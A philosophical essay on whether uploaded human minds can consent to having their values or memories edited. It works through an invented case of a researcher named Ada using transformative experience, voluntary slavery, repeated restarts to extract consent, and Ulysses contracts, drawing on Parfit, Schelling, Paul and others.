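# Consent to Having One's Own Mind Edited: Ulysses Contracts, Advance Directives and Approval After the Edit

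## Uploaded people, edits and what consent has to do

Whole brain emulation is a proposed way of running a particular person's mind as software. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, describes scanning one brain in detail, building a software model of its physiology, and running the model so faithfully that its internal causes and effects are essentially the same as the original's. If that works, and if a mind depends on this causal structure rather than on living tissue, the running program is an uploaded person, with the memories and desires of the person who was scanned.

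Anyone with access to an uploaded person's program could change the person directly, for example by removing a memory or adding a loyalty. A deliberate change of this kind is an edit. Persuasion and experience also change people, but they work through what a person notices and thinks about, which an edit can bypass. Consent is the obvious way to make an edit permissible, but it is an awkward one because an edit can change the attitudes that lead people to consent or object.

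### What an emulation would be

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an emulation, which matches them by implementing the same internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if a friend asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will probably make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The distinction matters for edits because a memory can be deleted only from a system that contains it.

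By December 2026 nobody had emulated a human brain. The Allen Institute, a neuroscience research institute, puts that a few decades away, and Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, say decades, "if ever". In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly, using a model of about 140,000 neurons to steer a simulated body. But its own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), lists learning, plasticity and internal state among the things largely missing, and those are roughly what an edit to memories or motives would act on. Within two weeks, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, a team at the University of Washington had trained a simulated worm's nervous system to walk a fly's body, so lifelike movement is weak evidence that a model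 reproduces the animal's brain. In November 2026 Stanford announced a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes an AI model that the team will train on some 14,000 hours of imaging from roughly 100 people, so it would not be a copy of any one person's brain.

A philosophical doubt would also remain even with better scanners. In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum (2022) recommends scepticism about whether a complete wiring diagram of a brain would be enough to reproduce personality, intelligence and experience, and whether it would be enough to reproduce the same individual. He thinks it is reasonable to say that a belief is whatever plays the role of a belief, but much harder to defend the same claim about seeing green or being motivated. If he is right about motivation, an emulation might hold the scanned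 person's beliefs without really wanting anything, and it would then be unclear what an edit to its wishes would change.

The question about consent is therefore conditional on emulation producing someone with experiences and wishes of their own. It doesn't depend on whether that someone is the same person as the one who was scanned, since an uploaded person would have a stake in their own mind either way. Likewise, "pre-edit self" and "post-edit self" mean the person as they are before and after an edit, whether or not those are the same person.

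### Anyone with access

People with ordinary brains are protected by the fact that nobody else can directly edit their minds. Sandberg points out that uploaded people would lack this protection. Anybody with access to the system they run on could erase or change the data that make up their mental states. Their survival would depend on hardware they might not control, and someone could copy them without their knowledge.

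Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, defines this exposure more precisely, using a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis. One person is vulnerable to another when they lack something they need to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other is free to withhold it. Chomanski makes this a matter of degree, so that a person is less vulnerable when they have more independent suppliers, when the need is less vital, or when tighter rules bind the supplier. An uploaded person who depends on a single operator for computing power is highly vulnerable by all three measures. The nearest human comparison is a very small child, but the uploaded person has an adult's mental abilities and may stay dependent for as long as they exist.

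To test intuitions about this, Chomanski imagines a device that someone could implant in a person undetected. By altering brain chemistry, it can change the person's personality, intelligence and moods at the press of a button, making a cheerful person depressed or a brilliant one below average. It also has a kill switch, never fails and cannot be destroyed, and somebody else holds the remote control. A genie then offers a man named Balthasar a bargain. A frozen embryo that would otherwise never develop will grow into a child with a good chance at a decent life, but the child will carry the device, and Balthasar alone will control it.

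Chomanski concludes that Balthasar may accept in a world where everyone, Balthasar included, reliably does what justice requires, but not in one where people are selfish and enjoy cruelty. The actual world falls in between, so much depends on institutions. Chomanski has little faith in a single regulator staffed by the same imperfect people. He prefers competing protection agencies that uploaded people could hire and leave, or competing jurisdictions whose citizenship they could choose. Sandberg suggested legal ownership of the hardware, strict privacy, and perhaps encrypted or tamper-resistant machines.

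These arguments concern who should hold the remote control more than when the holder may press the button. Even a perfectly just Balthasar has to know whether to press it if the grown child asks him to, or if the child asked ten years ago that he press it today whatever anyone says in the meantime. Saying that he will do what justice requires doesn't help, because what justice requires is in dispute. The market solution also has a gap. Competition protects customers who can become dissatisfied and go elsewhere, but an agency able to edit its customers could remove their dissatisfaction.

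Consent already plays a part in Chomanski's argument, though. Adults often depend on other people, as when they board a plane, and he thinks this is unobjectionable partly because they chose it. Someone who creates an emulated mind from scratch imposes dependence on a being who had no say. A person who volunteers for uploading is better placed, and Chomanski notes that, if uploading preserved identity, such people could contract for protection before the procedure. But a passenger who boards a flight to Lisbon agrees to be at the pilot's mercy only for that flight. Similarly, a person who accepts the vulnerability that comes with being uploaded has not thereby consented to any particular edit.

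### Kinds of edit

A rule that suits one edit may be absurd for another, because edits differ in size, in how reversible they are, and in which part of the person they change. An edit might remove a phobia of spiders, delete the memory of a car crash, make a convinced pacifist comfortable with war, or install loyalty to a company.

The size of an edit here means how much it changes the person's thought and conduct, and the amount of data changed is a poor guide to that. Somebody could lose the memory of a thousand commutes and be much the same, while a slight change in how much they care about money might redirect the rest of their life. Removing the phobia is normally a small edit, but it could be a large one for someone who chose where to live and work because of the fear.

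An operator could undo an edit to an uploaded person by restoring a backup made before it, but this would discard everything the post-edit self had lived through. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg describes a similar loss, in which an emulation risks its life, is destroyed, and comes back from a backup without the memories formed since the backup was made. The loss would be trivial an hour after an edit but terrible after ten years. Perhaps a more delicate procedure could reverse the edit alone and keep the later memories, but that would be a second edit and would need its own justification.

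Even when an edit can be reversed, the person may never ask for that. Someone who misses an old fear can ask to have it back. But someone whose memory of a crash was removed may not know there is anything to ask for, and someone in whom a loyalty was installed may see the offer to remove it as an invitation to betrayal.

What an edit changes probably matters most for consent. People with a phobia often think the fear is silly and want it gone, so removing it is consistent with a judgment they have already made and leaves their standards unchanged. Deleting a memory removes evidence, possibly including evidence that the edit happened. Changing a core value changes the standard the person would later use to judge the edit. Changing a loyalty raises an additional worry, because whoever the person becomes loyal to stands to gain, and may well also control the computers running the upload.

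### What makes consent valid

In medicine and research, consent ordinarily counts as valid when four conditions hold. The person has capacity, meaning they can understand, weigh and communicate the particular decision. Capacity depends on the decision, so a confused patient may be able to refuse a visitor but unable to choose between two operations. The person also has adequate information about the proposed treatment or study, its risks and the alternatives, including doing nothing. The choice is voluntary, meaning nobody has obtained it through threats, deceit or pressure that leaves no reasonable way to refuse. Finally, the person can withdraw beforehand or, where stopping is possible, partway through.

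Even in ordinary medicine, patients cannot always withdraw consent. A patient under general anaesthetic cannot call off the operation, but they wake with the same values as before and can object to what the surgeon did. An edit to someone's values removes this safeguard too, because the person who might complain afterwards would be judging the edit by their edited values.

Valid consent provides authorization, which is whatever makes it permissible to do to someone what would otherwise wrong them. Whether an act is authorized is a separate question from whether it does the person good. A surgeon who operates on a competent adult over a clear refusal wrongs that patient even if the operation saves their life. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger authorizes an operation that does their own body no good. Bradley and Saad rely on a similar separation when they assume that there can be wrongs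 without harms, as when someone takes an undue risk with another person's interests and no harm results.

The benefit of an edit does not authorize it, though it is especially tempting to act as if it did. Whoever wants to make the edit can usually say that the person will be calmer or happier afterwards, and a competent edit will make this true. Doctors do treat unconscious patients because treatment will benefit them, but only when nobody can ask the patient in time. A running emulation of a healthy adult can answer questions, so that excuse doesn't apply. An operator who points to the good results instead of asking has only given a reason for wanting permission.

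### Ada

An invented case helps separate the possible answers. Ada is an uploaded researcher who is good at her work and likes it. At six o'clock she wants to stop, because she also likes music, her friends and doing nothing in particular. The institute that employs her owns the computers she runs on, and it has the means to edit her to remove her wish for free time and make her devoted to her work. Suppose the edit would go perfectly. She would keep her memories, skills and sense of humour, feel no pain, and gladly spend every waking hour in the laboratory.

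The edit changes something central to what Ada cares about, and because of who benefits, it comes close to installing a loyalty. (Bradley and Saad's invented emulation Emma, whose makers modify her goals, is a similar case.) The institute keeps a backup, so it could reverse the edit, but reversal would do more harm with every month she lives afterward. Whether the edit would be good for Ada is debatable. She would have fewer frustrated wishes but would lose most of what now fills her evenings. Even if the institute showed that the edit would be good for her, it would still have to say what entitled it to go ahead, and it might offer four justifications.

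- Consent at the time. Ada, unedited and well informed, agrees in the morning, and the institute makes the edit in the afternoon.
- An earlier binding commitment. In January Ada arranges for the institute to make the edit in June even if she refuses when June comes. This is a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his orders to release him; psychiatry has a working version in the self-binding directive.
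- A directive applied by others. Ada writes down what she wants for a time when she can no longer decide, or has changed a great deal, and someone else has to interpret the document and apply it to whoever she is by then. People already write such instructions in case of dementia.
- Later approval. Nobody asks Ada beforehand. The institute makes the edit, and afterwards she says that she is glad of it.

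Ada might refuse the edit today, have asked for it last year and praise it next week, all sincerely, so the institute cannot decide by counting her statements and needs a reason to give one of them priority. Later approval is the easiest for the institute to obtain, because once Ada is devoted to her work she would very likely approve of whatever made her so, and the institute can make her devoted whenever it likes.

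## Consent given just before an edit

Suppose Ada asks for the edit herself. She tells the institute that she is tired of being pulled in two directions at six o'clock and would rather want nothing but her work. Her capacity isn't in doubt, because she can describe the edit, say what she would lose by it and explain why she wants it anyway. Many patients can't do as much before an operation. If consent given just before an edit can ever authorize a large change to someone's values, it ought to here. But consent also has to be informed, free of pressure and open to withdrawal, and each of these conditions is harder to meet for Ada than for a patient.

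### What Ada can know beforehand

Ada may not know what she is choosing, even if the institute tells her how long the edit takes, what the backup covers and how many hours a day she will probably work afterwards. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, the philosopher L. A. Paul (2019) imagines Dracula offering to make you a vampire, at midnight, with no second chance. Friends who have accepted recommend it warmly, but one of them adds that you have to become a vampire to understand its value. Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if you cannot know what it is like without having it, and personally transformative if it changes your core preferences. Becoming a vampire would be both, and she thinks having a child often is too.

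This is a problem for the usual account of rational choice, on which you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* illustrates the method with a $100 bet on a football team that has an even chance of winning. A win brings $105, so the bet is worth 0.5 × 105 − 0.5 × 100, or $2.50. Paul argues that in a transformative choice you can't assign the outcome a value, because you can't work out how good it would be for you by imagining it. Even if you could imagine it, the method doesn't tell you whether to value it by the preferences you have now or by those you would have afterwards.

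Ada may already have a fair idea of what life after the edit would feel like. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, objects that people can know a good deal about parenthood in advance. She had a sister seven years younger and a close friend with a baby, and motherhood felt much as she had imagined. Similarly, Ada has had days when she looked up from her work and found it was nine at night, and life after the edit might be a long run of such days.

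When it comes to the change in her values, however, Ada is in a worse position than Paul's parents. Their values change because of something they discover, since they come to care about a child by getting to know one. Chang (2015) points out in *Transformative Choices* that an event can also transform someone without an experience causing the change, and gives the example of a pill that scrambles your brain. Ada's edit would be like the pill, but more precise. She would rank her research and music differently without learning anything new about either, so she can't expect the later ranking to be better informed.

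One proposal for choices like this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Richard Pettigrew, is to weight the values of a person's past, present and future selves, add them up and choose the option with the highest total. This rule would be risky for Ada, whatever its merits for prospective parents, because the institute decides what her future self will value. The more weight she gives that self, the more the institute can influence her choice.

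### Asking people who have had the edit

Someone who doesn't know what an experience is like can ask people who have had it. Harman imagines a box that many people have opened. They all say it gave them an amazing experience unlike anything they had expected, they don't seem deluded, and their lives seem more fulfilling than before. You can't picture what is in the box, but you have good reason to believe that opening it would be worthwhile, and it is rational to open it. If they had all come away miserable, you would have equally good reason to leave it shut.

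Paul replies that other people can tell you what it was like for them, but not what it will be like for you, and that a choice this personal should rest on values you yourself have assigned. This standard is too high for consent, though it may be a good one for living authentically. A patient can validly agree to lose a leg without being able to imagine life with one leg. If consent required being able to imagine the result, hardly anyone could consent to anything life-changing, so other people's testimony seems enough to fill the first of Paul's two gaps.

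The evidence does have to come from people like Ada. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this point, which it takes from Sarah Moss, with invented figures. Suppose half of all women who give birth call the experience miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one can't conclude that she has a one in two chance of finding birth miraculous. Likewise, if nine in ten of the institute's edited staff are pleased with the edit, Ada needs to know whether they volunteered because they had never much liked their evenings.

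A worse difficulty is that the edit has changed the people who testify about it. Paul raises this about the vampires, whose desires Dracula's kiss may have twisted. Harman develops her 2009 argument about future gladness into a worry about honest and perfectly reasonable people. A student who predicts that she will be glad to have studied for an exam has a good reason to study, because she already cares about the exam. A fourteen-year-old who predicts that she will be glad to have had a baby is probably right too, but this gives her no reason to have one now. Her gladness would come from loving a child who doesn't yet exist, and it would be reasonable even if having the baby had made her life worse. Parents who infer "my life is better for it" from "I'm glad I did it" are therefore unreliable witnesses.

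Harman recommends asking these witnesses for their reasons instead of ignoring what they say. We should discount a mother's verdict if her main reason is that otherwise she wouldn't have had this particular child. But if she has honestly compared what she gained and lost with what she would have had in the other life, the worry about attachment gives us no reason to doubt her.

Suppose Ada applies Harman's test to Bruno, a colleague whom the institute edited last spring. Bruno passes, because he isn't confusing attachment with comparison. He lists what he gave up (a string quartet on Thursdays, most of his friends) and what he got (two good papers, no more dread on Sunday nights), and judges that he gained more than he lost. But he made that comparison using preferences the institute had adjusted. Harman's clear-eyed mother presumably still wants free weekends, so she knows what they are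 worth to someone who wants them. Bruno remembers his Thursdays but no longer wants them back. Harman's test was designed to detect people who reason badly from their values, so it can miss someone like Bruno, who reasons well from values that someone else installed.

Ada should probably trust Bruno's facts but give little weight to his judgment of them. He can tell her that he stopped answering letters in the second week, but she should decide how much that matters while she still cares about answering letters.

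### Asking an edited copy

A person with an ordinary brain can only ask other people, but Ada could question an edited copy of herself. The institute could copy her program, edit the copy and run it for a month so that she could talk to it. This answers Moss's point, since the copy was exactly like Ada until the edit. It also largely meets Paul's demand to know what it would be like for *her*. Ada could find out whether the copy still laughs at the same jokes and whether the edit has had unintended effects.

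The copy's recommendation, though, would be worth no more than Bruno's, and perhaps less. It is devoted to the institute's research, it can see that a second devoted Ada would help, and it knows which arguments work on her. A record of how it spent the month would be safer evidence than an interview. (An unedited copy could read the same record and at least judge it by Ada's present standards.)

The copy's welfare matters too. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that whoever causes a particular instance of a digital mind to exist must consider its welfare, if it is the kind of being that has moral status. A copy of Ada has whatever status Ada has. IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay about testing software for copying minds, compares such tests to experimental treatment for a newborn, which parents may approve if they have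 the child's interests at heart and aren't mainly concerned with the experiment's success. By that measure, Ada would be a poor choice to consent on the copy's behalf, because she wants the experiment for what it will tell her. But the copy doesn't need a proxy, because it wakes up as a competent adult and can give or refuse consent itself.

That undermines much of the plan. Before the edit, the copy knows only what Ada knows, so its consent would be as ill-informed as the consent the trial was supposed to improve. Ada could promise to go through with it whether she turns out to be the original or the copy, and that promise would count for something. But the copy may change its mind once it wakes up as the trial subject, and the institute would have to take its refusal as seriously as Ada's.

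Deleting the edited copy at the end of the month would also be wrong. The copy would want to go on living and working, and the institute would be killing someone for having served as a source of information. Bradley and Saad consider whether saving backups would avoid this kind of wrong, and they ask what would ensure that nobody eventually destroys the backups too. The decent course would be to keep the copy running, but the institute would then have a tireless researcher whatever Ada decided. That is a reason to scrutinize any institute that is keen on trials.

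### Saying no to the owner of the hardware

The director might sincerely tell Ada that she is free to refuse the edit, but mention at the same meeting that next year's computing budget is tight. Nobody has threatened her. But while a human employee can resign and go home, Ada would remain on machines belonging to the people she had just disappointed, who could slow her down, pause her or switch her off. If a sensible person in her position would fear what might follow a refusal, she can't safely refuse, whatever the director intends.

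Dependence alone can't invalidate consent, or Ada couldn't even consent to having the institute remove a fear of spiders. It matters more what she would lose by refusing and who wants her to agree. The institute gains almost nothing from curing the phobia and a great deal from the devotion. Bradley and Saad note that we ask for much stronger evidence of informed consent when someone gives a kidney to a stranger than when they have routine treatment for their own benefit. An edit that makes Ada a better employee should require the stronger evidence too. At the least, someone other than the institute should guarantee her running time before anyone asks her to consent, and the guarantee should hold whichever way she answers.

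Even with guaranteed hardware, workers would still feel pressure from each other to accept the edit. Once Bruno and a dozen others have taken it, a researcher who stops at six looks slow. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is not a reliable protection where there is market demand for compliance, because one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. Each copy might freely agree to its own conditions and still make refusal harder for everyone else.

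The institute might also try to change Ada's willingness directly, for example by making a small edit that makes her more agreeable and then asking her to consent to the large one. Bradley and Saad call this a start-up problem. Consent produced by a process comes too late to authorize that process. The institute would have needed Ada's permission for the small edit before that edit made her more agreeable.

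### Asking until she agrees

The institute could get a yes from Ada without editing her. It saves her state at eight on Monday morning and asks for her consent at nine. If she refuses, it shuts her down, restores the eight o'clock save and asks again. Ada doesn't remember the earlier conversation, so each time she believes she is being asked for the first time. The makers of Bradley and Saad's Emma respond to unwelcome choices in a similar way, but they adjust her as well as erasing her memory before they test her again.

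Suppose Ada is firmly but not immovably against the edit, and one run in fifty ends in a yes. If the runs are independent, the institute has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98^100) of getting at least one yes in 100 runs, and a slightly better than even chance in 35. Since Ada doesn't remember being asked before, she can't get tired of the question or complain about being asked again.

The calculation holds only if something varies between runs, because a program that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs gives the same answer unless it contains some randomness. The institute could vary the wording, the hour or her mood. Emma's makers discover that she does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just had a nap and is back from a nice vacation. An operator that can choose the state in which someone works can also choose the state in which she is asked for consent,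 and deliberately searching for a state in which she agrees might take far fewer than 100 attempts.

On its face, Ada's eventual yes seems to be valid consent. She is competent and sincere when she gives it, nobody has tampered with her values, and her conversation with the director might match, word for word, one that would count as consent if it were their only conversation.

One reason is that such a yes is hardly evidence of what she wants. The reluctant Ada says yes 2% of the time, while a willing Ada would say yes 90% of the time. If the institute asks only once, a yes is 45 times as likely to come from a willing Ada as from the reluctant one. If it asks up to 100 times and reports only that it got a yes, a willing Ada is virtually certain to have said yes at least once, but the reluctant Ada also has an 87% chance of having done so. The ratio falls to about 1.15, so an outsider who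 hears the report learns almost nothing about what she wants.

The more important reason is that asking for consent is meant to give people the power to stop something by refusing. In the restart scheme, Ada's refusal only brings on the next attempt, so she has no control over whether the edit happens.

If each run is a separate person, the one who finally agrees might speak for herself, but the institute has ended dozens of others for refusing. It has also hidden from her that dozens of people exactly like her had just refused, which she would surely want to know. Telling her would end the deception, but the institute could keep restarting until a run agreed even after hearing the number. A better rule would be that the first answer stands until Ada, remembering it, chooses to reopen the matter. For that rule to protect her, somebody other than the institute would have to keep the log of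 restarts.

### Giving up the power to withdraw

Suppose Ada has the facts, her running time is safe, and the institute asked her only once. She can change her mind until the edit begins. Afterwards she would still have the formal right to restore the backup, but she would no longer want to, so agreeing to the edit means giving up withdrawal in practice.

The nearest comparison outside medicine is an agreement that gives away the power to make further decisions. The classic discussion is John Stuart Mill's treatment of selling oneself into slavery in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought that others should leave people alone in matters that concern only themselves, but he approved of the law's refusal to enforce such a sale. He argues that we respect a person's voluntary choices out of regard for their liberty, and because choosing something is evidence that they find it desirable or at least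 endurable. Someone who sells himself gives up all future use of his liberty in one act, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. His staying afterwards is no evidence that he is content, since he can't leave. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom cannot require that he be "free not to be free".

Mill's slave may well want to leave but can't, while Ada could leave after her edit but never wants to. Taken literally, Mill's argument doesn't count her as a slave, since she chooses her situation again every day. But Mill relied on continued choice because it is normally evidence of how well a life suits the person living it, and Ada's would mostly be evidence that the edit had worked. If that was his reason for caring whether people can leave, it counts against her edit as well.

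Philosophers' answers to Mill have different implications for Ada. Sneddon quotes Gerald Dworkin, who accepts the spirit of the argument and bases the objection on the need to preserve a person's liberty to make future choices. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson (1980) summarizes Dworkin's broader view as, roughly, that we may restrict people's liberty to improve their ability to lead a rationally ordered life. That principle could work badly here, because a woman who wants only one thing may lead a very well-ordered life. Arneson also describes Joel Feinberg's position that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or for as long as it takes to find out whether it is. On that test, Ada could have her edit after a waiting period and some searching questions.

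Others think that people may sell themselves. *Voluntary Slavery* (Frederick, 2014) lists several, including Robert Nozick and Judith Jarvis Thomson, who say so without argument, and Hillel Steiner, who holds that a person can waive the right of self-ownership like any other right. Walter Block and Stephen Kershnar appeal to desperate cases, such as a parent who sells himself to buy food or medicine for his family. Those cases may show that accepting such a bargain can be reasonable, but they give weaker support to the claim that the buyer may hold the seller to it, and the institute is in the buyer's position.

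As a compromise, Frederick would forbid lifelong contracts but enforce renewable ones of up to perhaps five years. He thinks that each of us has to discover what sort of life suits us by trying one and seeing whether it fails. Some people may flourish under another's command, and they can only find this out by trying it. But anyone can be wrong about it, and a lifelong contract would stop them from correcting the mistake. Mill would probably have objected even to fixed-term contracts, since in his letters he condemned voluntary "coolie" labour contracts as a form of slavery.

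A fixed term looks like the best offer the institute could make Ada. It would edit her in January, restore her old values in June, and then let her decide whether to go back to the edited ones. For this to work as an experiment, she would have to remember the months between, so the institute would have to reverse only the edit instead of restoring the January backup. Frederick's servant reaches the end of the contract with their judgment unaltered by it, and can say that it was a mistake. But Ada would reach June devoted to her work and would very likely ask the institute to leave her as she is. To change her back, the institute would have to override a competent person's refusal, and its only authority would be her agreement in January.

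## Ulysses contracts: binding a later self

If Ada agreed in January to let the institute change her back in June, whatever she said by then, that would be a Ulysses contract. People often tell the story behind the name loosely, and some of its details matter here.

### What Ulysses arranged

In Book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses (Odysseus in Greek) about the Sirens, who sit in a meadow beside a heap of dead men's bones and sing to passing ships. She tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to listen himself, the crew should tie him to the mast, and if he begs them to let him go, they should tie him tighter. When Ulysses passes this on to the crew, he leaves out that listening is his choice and says Circe told him alone to listen. The Sirens promise that he will go on his way a wiser man. He wants to stay and signals with his eyebrows for the men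 to untie him, but two of them add more rope. Once the song is out of earshot, the crew take out the wax and release him.

The ropes let Ulysses hear the Sirens' song and live. He could have survived without them by putting wax in his own ears, as his crew did. He knew from Circe what he would want when the time came, and that the danger would end once the ship had passed. His men had nothing to gain from keeping him tied up, and they didn't alter his mind. When they added more rope, he presumably wanted the Sirens as much as before. In *Ulysses Contracts*, a dissertation on the use of these contracts in mental illness, Spellecy (2002) argues that the original arrangement protected Ulysses's autonomy and his plans, but that modern contracts differ from it in ways that need further justification.

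What he did is called precommitment, which means limiting your later choices because you expect to want something different by then. The social theorist Jon Elster, whose *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) made the episode a standard example, treats precommitment as a remedy for imperfect rationality. People can make sensible plans but often lack the will to follow them, so they make straying harder in advance. A smoker who tells her friends she is quitting has made it harder to smoke again, because she would have to put up with their remarks.

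In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling distinguishes such cases from ordinary changes of mood. Someone who isn't hungry after breakfast can still order dinner sensibly, because they want the meal to suit their appetite that evening. Precommitment makes sense when someone wants to avoid acting on a later preference. Schelling knows that he will want to watch the late film, so he asks for a hotel room without a television, and he would pay extra to have the set disconnected.

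### Three contracts for Ada

Ada might want any of three later preferences about an edit to lose.

In a directive to edit, Ada tells the institute in January to make her devoted to her work in June even if she refuses by then, perhaps because she expects to lose her nerve. In June, Ada, unedited and clear-headed, says no. To enforce the contract, the institute has to edit the mind of someone who is telling it to stop.

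In a directive not to edit, Ada instructs the institute never to make her devoted, even if she asks. In June, after a run of late nights and another meeting about the computing budget, she does ask. To enforce this contract, the institute only has to leave her alone. That seems to need little justification, because people don't normally need special authority to decline a request. But the directive does bind the institute, which would like to say yes and can't accept her June request as sufficient consent. Refusing her could also be cruel. Suppose Ada had ruled out every kind of edit, and by June she has an unbearable memory that only the institute can remove.

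The fixed-term trial would need a directive to restore, which tells the institute to bring back her old values in June even if she objects. Here too the institute has to edit an objecting person. But her objection comes from the values the trial installed, and she agreed to the edit only on condition that it would end. The case against restoring her is that the person who objects has lived for five months and may have new friends and a half-finished paper.

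A reason for enforcing one of these contracts may not justify enforcing another. If the institute could show that Ada was panicking in June, that would support the directive to edit but not the directive to restore, because the post-edit Ada is calm. If her June wishes came from tampering, that would support the directive to restore. It can't support the directive to edit, because when that directive applies, nobody has tampered with her yet.

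### An argument for enforcement

Someone who wanted to enforce all three might argue as follows.

1. A competent person may bind their own future.
2. The person who objects later is the same person who signed.
3. The later objection has less authority than the earlier instruction.
4. So other people may override the objection.

There is a good case for allowing people to bind themselves. Schelling points out that freedom includes the freedom to incur obligations, since a promise is useful only if others believe you have to keep it. Courts hold people to contracts they have come to regret. But they have been less firm on matters of great personal significance, according to *Binding Future Selves* (2014), a law article that argues against automatically favouring the later self. An edit to one's central values would surely be such a matter.

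Schelling thinks American law has a real gap because it gives people no way to bind themselves purely for their own good. He observes that a health farm can't legally hold a guest who asks to leave, and that nobody can write a will they are unable to change. Joining the Army does bind a person, but only because the Army has its own interest in the contract. He imagines ways to fill the gap, such as a standing warrant for the police to search his house for cigarettes.

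Schelling then raises doubts about such commitments. A man who has arranged to pay a penalty for smoking may learn that he is dying and might as well smoke. The wrong self may also sign first, as when Mr. Hyde obliges Dr. Jekyll to keep the potion in the house. Schelling worries most that other people may coerce someone into a "voluntary" commitment. He mentions a Los Angeles judge who offered probation to a mother on welfare, convicted of fraud, if she agreed to be sterilized. Ada's institute could likewise make next year's computing time conditional on a signed directive to edit, then use the directive to override her refusal months later.

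Appealing to autonomy doesn't settle whether to enforce a Ulysses contract either. According to Kopeikin, the philosopher Jennifer Radden agrees that binding oneself is a central expression of autonomy but thinks that changing one's mind is one too. If she is right, enforcing the contract protects one exercise of autonomy by overriding another, and we need a further reason to choose between them.

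### Why Ada can't simply cancel

The person who receives a promise can normally cancel it. If a friend promises to drive you to the airport, you can let the friend off. But if you promise yourself never to smoke again, you also receive the promise, so you can let yourself off as soon as you want a cigarette. Schelling offers this as one explanation for why the law doesn't recognize binding promises to oneself.

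Bringing in somebody else doesn't obviously help. Ada gets the institute to promise that it will edit her in June, and in June she tells it to forget the promise. She was the one who received it, so why isn't that the end of the matter? (A rope doesn't raise this puzzle, because it holds whether or not anyone has cancelled anything. Ulysses's sailors do raise it, because they could have untied him.)

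Schelling imagines a law that would let people make contracts from which they couldn't release the other party. Ada needs a contract like that, but the idea doesn't explain why her release shouldn't count. Bielby (2012), in *Ulysses Arrangements in Psychiatric Treatment*, suggests that the signer waives a right. On this view, a single person gives up in advance the right to exercise full choice in a particular situation, and no earlier self has a claim against a later one. People do give up some rights for good, as when they give someone a present. But Ada still has her mind in June, and it isn't clear why she can't take back a right over it that she waived in January, if no one has acted on the waiver yet.

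Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, gives a better explanation for the easy cases. If you ask a friend never to give you cigarettes and later beg for one, your begging doesn't release the friend, because addiction clouds your judgment. Extreme pain and extraordinary temptation, as with Ulysses at the mast, can do the same. But most of us believe that a person whose judgment is not clouded can cancel any promise made to them. That would rule out enforcing a Ulysses contract against anyone who is thinking clearly, unless the person who tries to cancel the promise is not the same person who received it.

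### The Russian nobleman

Parfit tests that possibility with a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his later self. Years later, when he is middle-aged and cynical, he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

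This case is much harder than the Sirens because the husband has changed his mind without being ill or in the grip of a passing temptation. Parfit stipulates that his wife doesn't take the change as proof that he can no longer judge. She may still feel that giving in would betray the young man she married. Parfit explains this feeling by treating survival over time as a matter of psychological links, such as memory and character, which can be stronger or weaker. After a large enough change, it can be natural to speak of a new self. The middle-aged man then can't release his wife from her promise to the young man, much as nobody can release you from a promise you made to a friend, now dead, to help his children.

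Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, turns this explanation around. Parfit also holds that a self can bind only itself by a promise. If the middle-aged man is a different self, then the young one was giving away somebody else's inheritance. The same trouble arises for Ada. If she is still the same person in June, it seems that she can call the contract off. If she is someone else, then in January she signed on behalf of a person who never agreed. The argument for enforcement needs one person when Ada signs and two when she tries to cancel. (Elster came to a similar worry about politics. In *Ulysses Unbound*, from 2000, he argued that people who write constitutions often mean to bind others and not themselves.)

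Beck also objects that twenty years will have changed the wife too, so by Parfit's reasoning her promise may have lost some or all of its force. Beck adds that the husband has kept many of his memories, projects and traits. She made her promise to the whole man, not just to the socialist in him, so he should keep some right to release her. Beck writes that it is "anybody's guess" whether his partial right cancels her partial duty.

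One can also admire the wife without believing in successive selves, because the peasants need the land. Suppose the young man had cared just as much about eating only rye bread and had made her promise to keep white bread from him for life. If he asked for a white roll at fifty, it would be absurd for her to refuse. So some of the sympathy for her probably comes from the fact that the promise helps other people, and that part doesn't carry over to a contract about Ada's evenings.

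### Why the later refusal might count for less

If talk of separate selves doesn't help, the case for enforcement depends on showing that Ada's June refusal has less authority than her January instruction. Her better understanding in January isn't enough to show this. Schelling describes a film of *Moby Dick* in which three seamen hold Captain Ahab down while the blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab begs them to stop, and he knows exactly what is happening until the iron touches him. Schelling first thought it obvious that they should hold him. Later he decided that he couldn't tell whether an hour of such pain was worth a life, and that he had taken sides by backing the Ahab who wanted to live. He notes a similar bias in his views about getting up in the morning, since he writes only when he is awake and the self that would rather stay in bed has no say. Directives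 can have the same bias, because people write them in the frame of mind that the directives favour.

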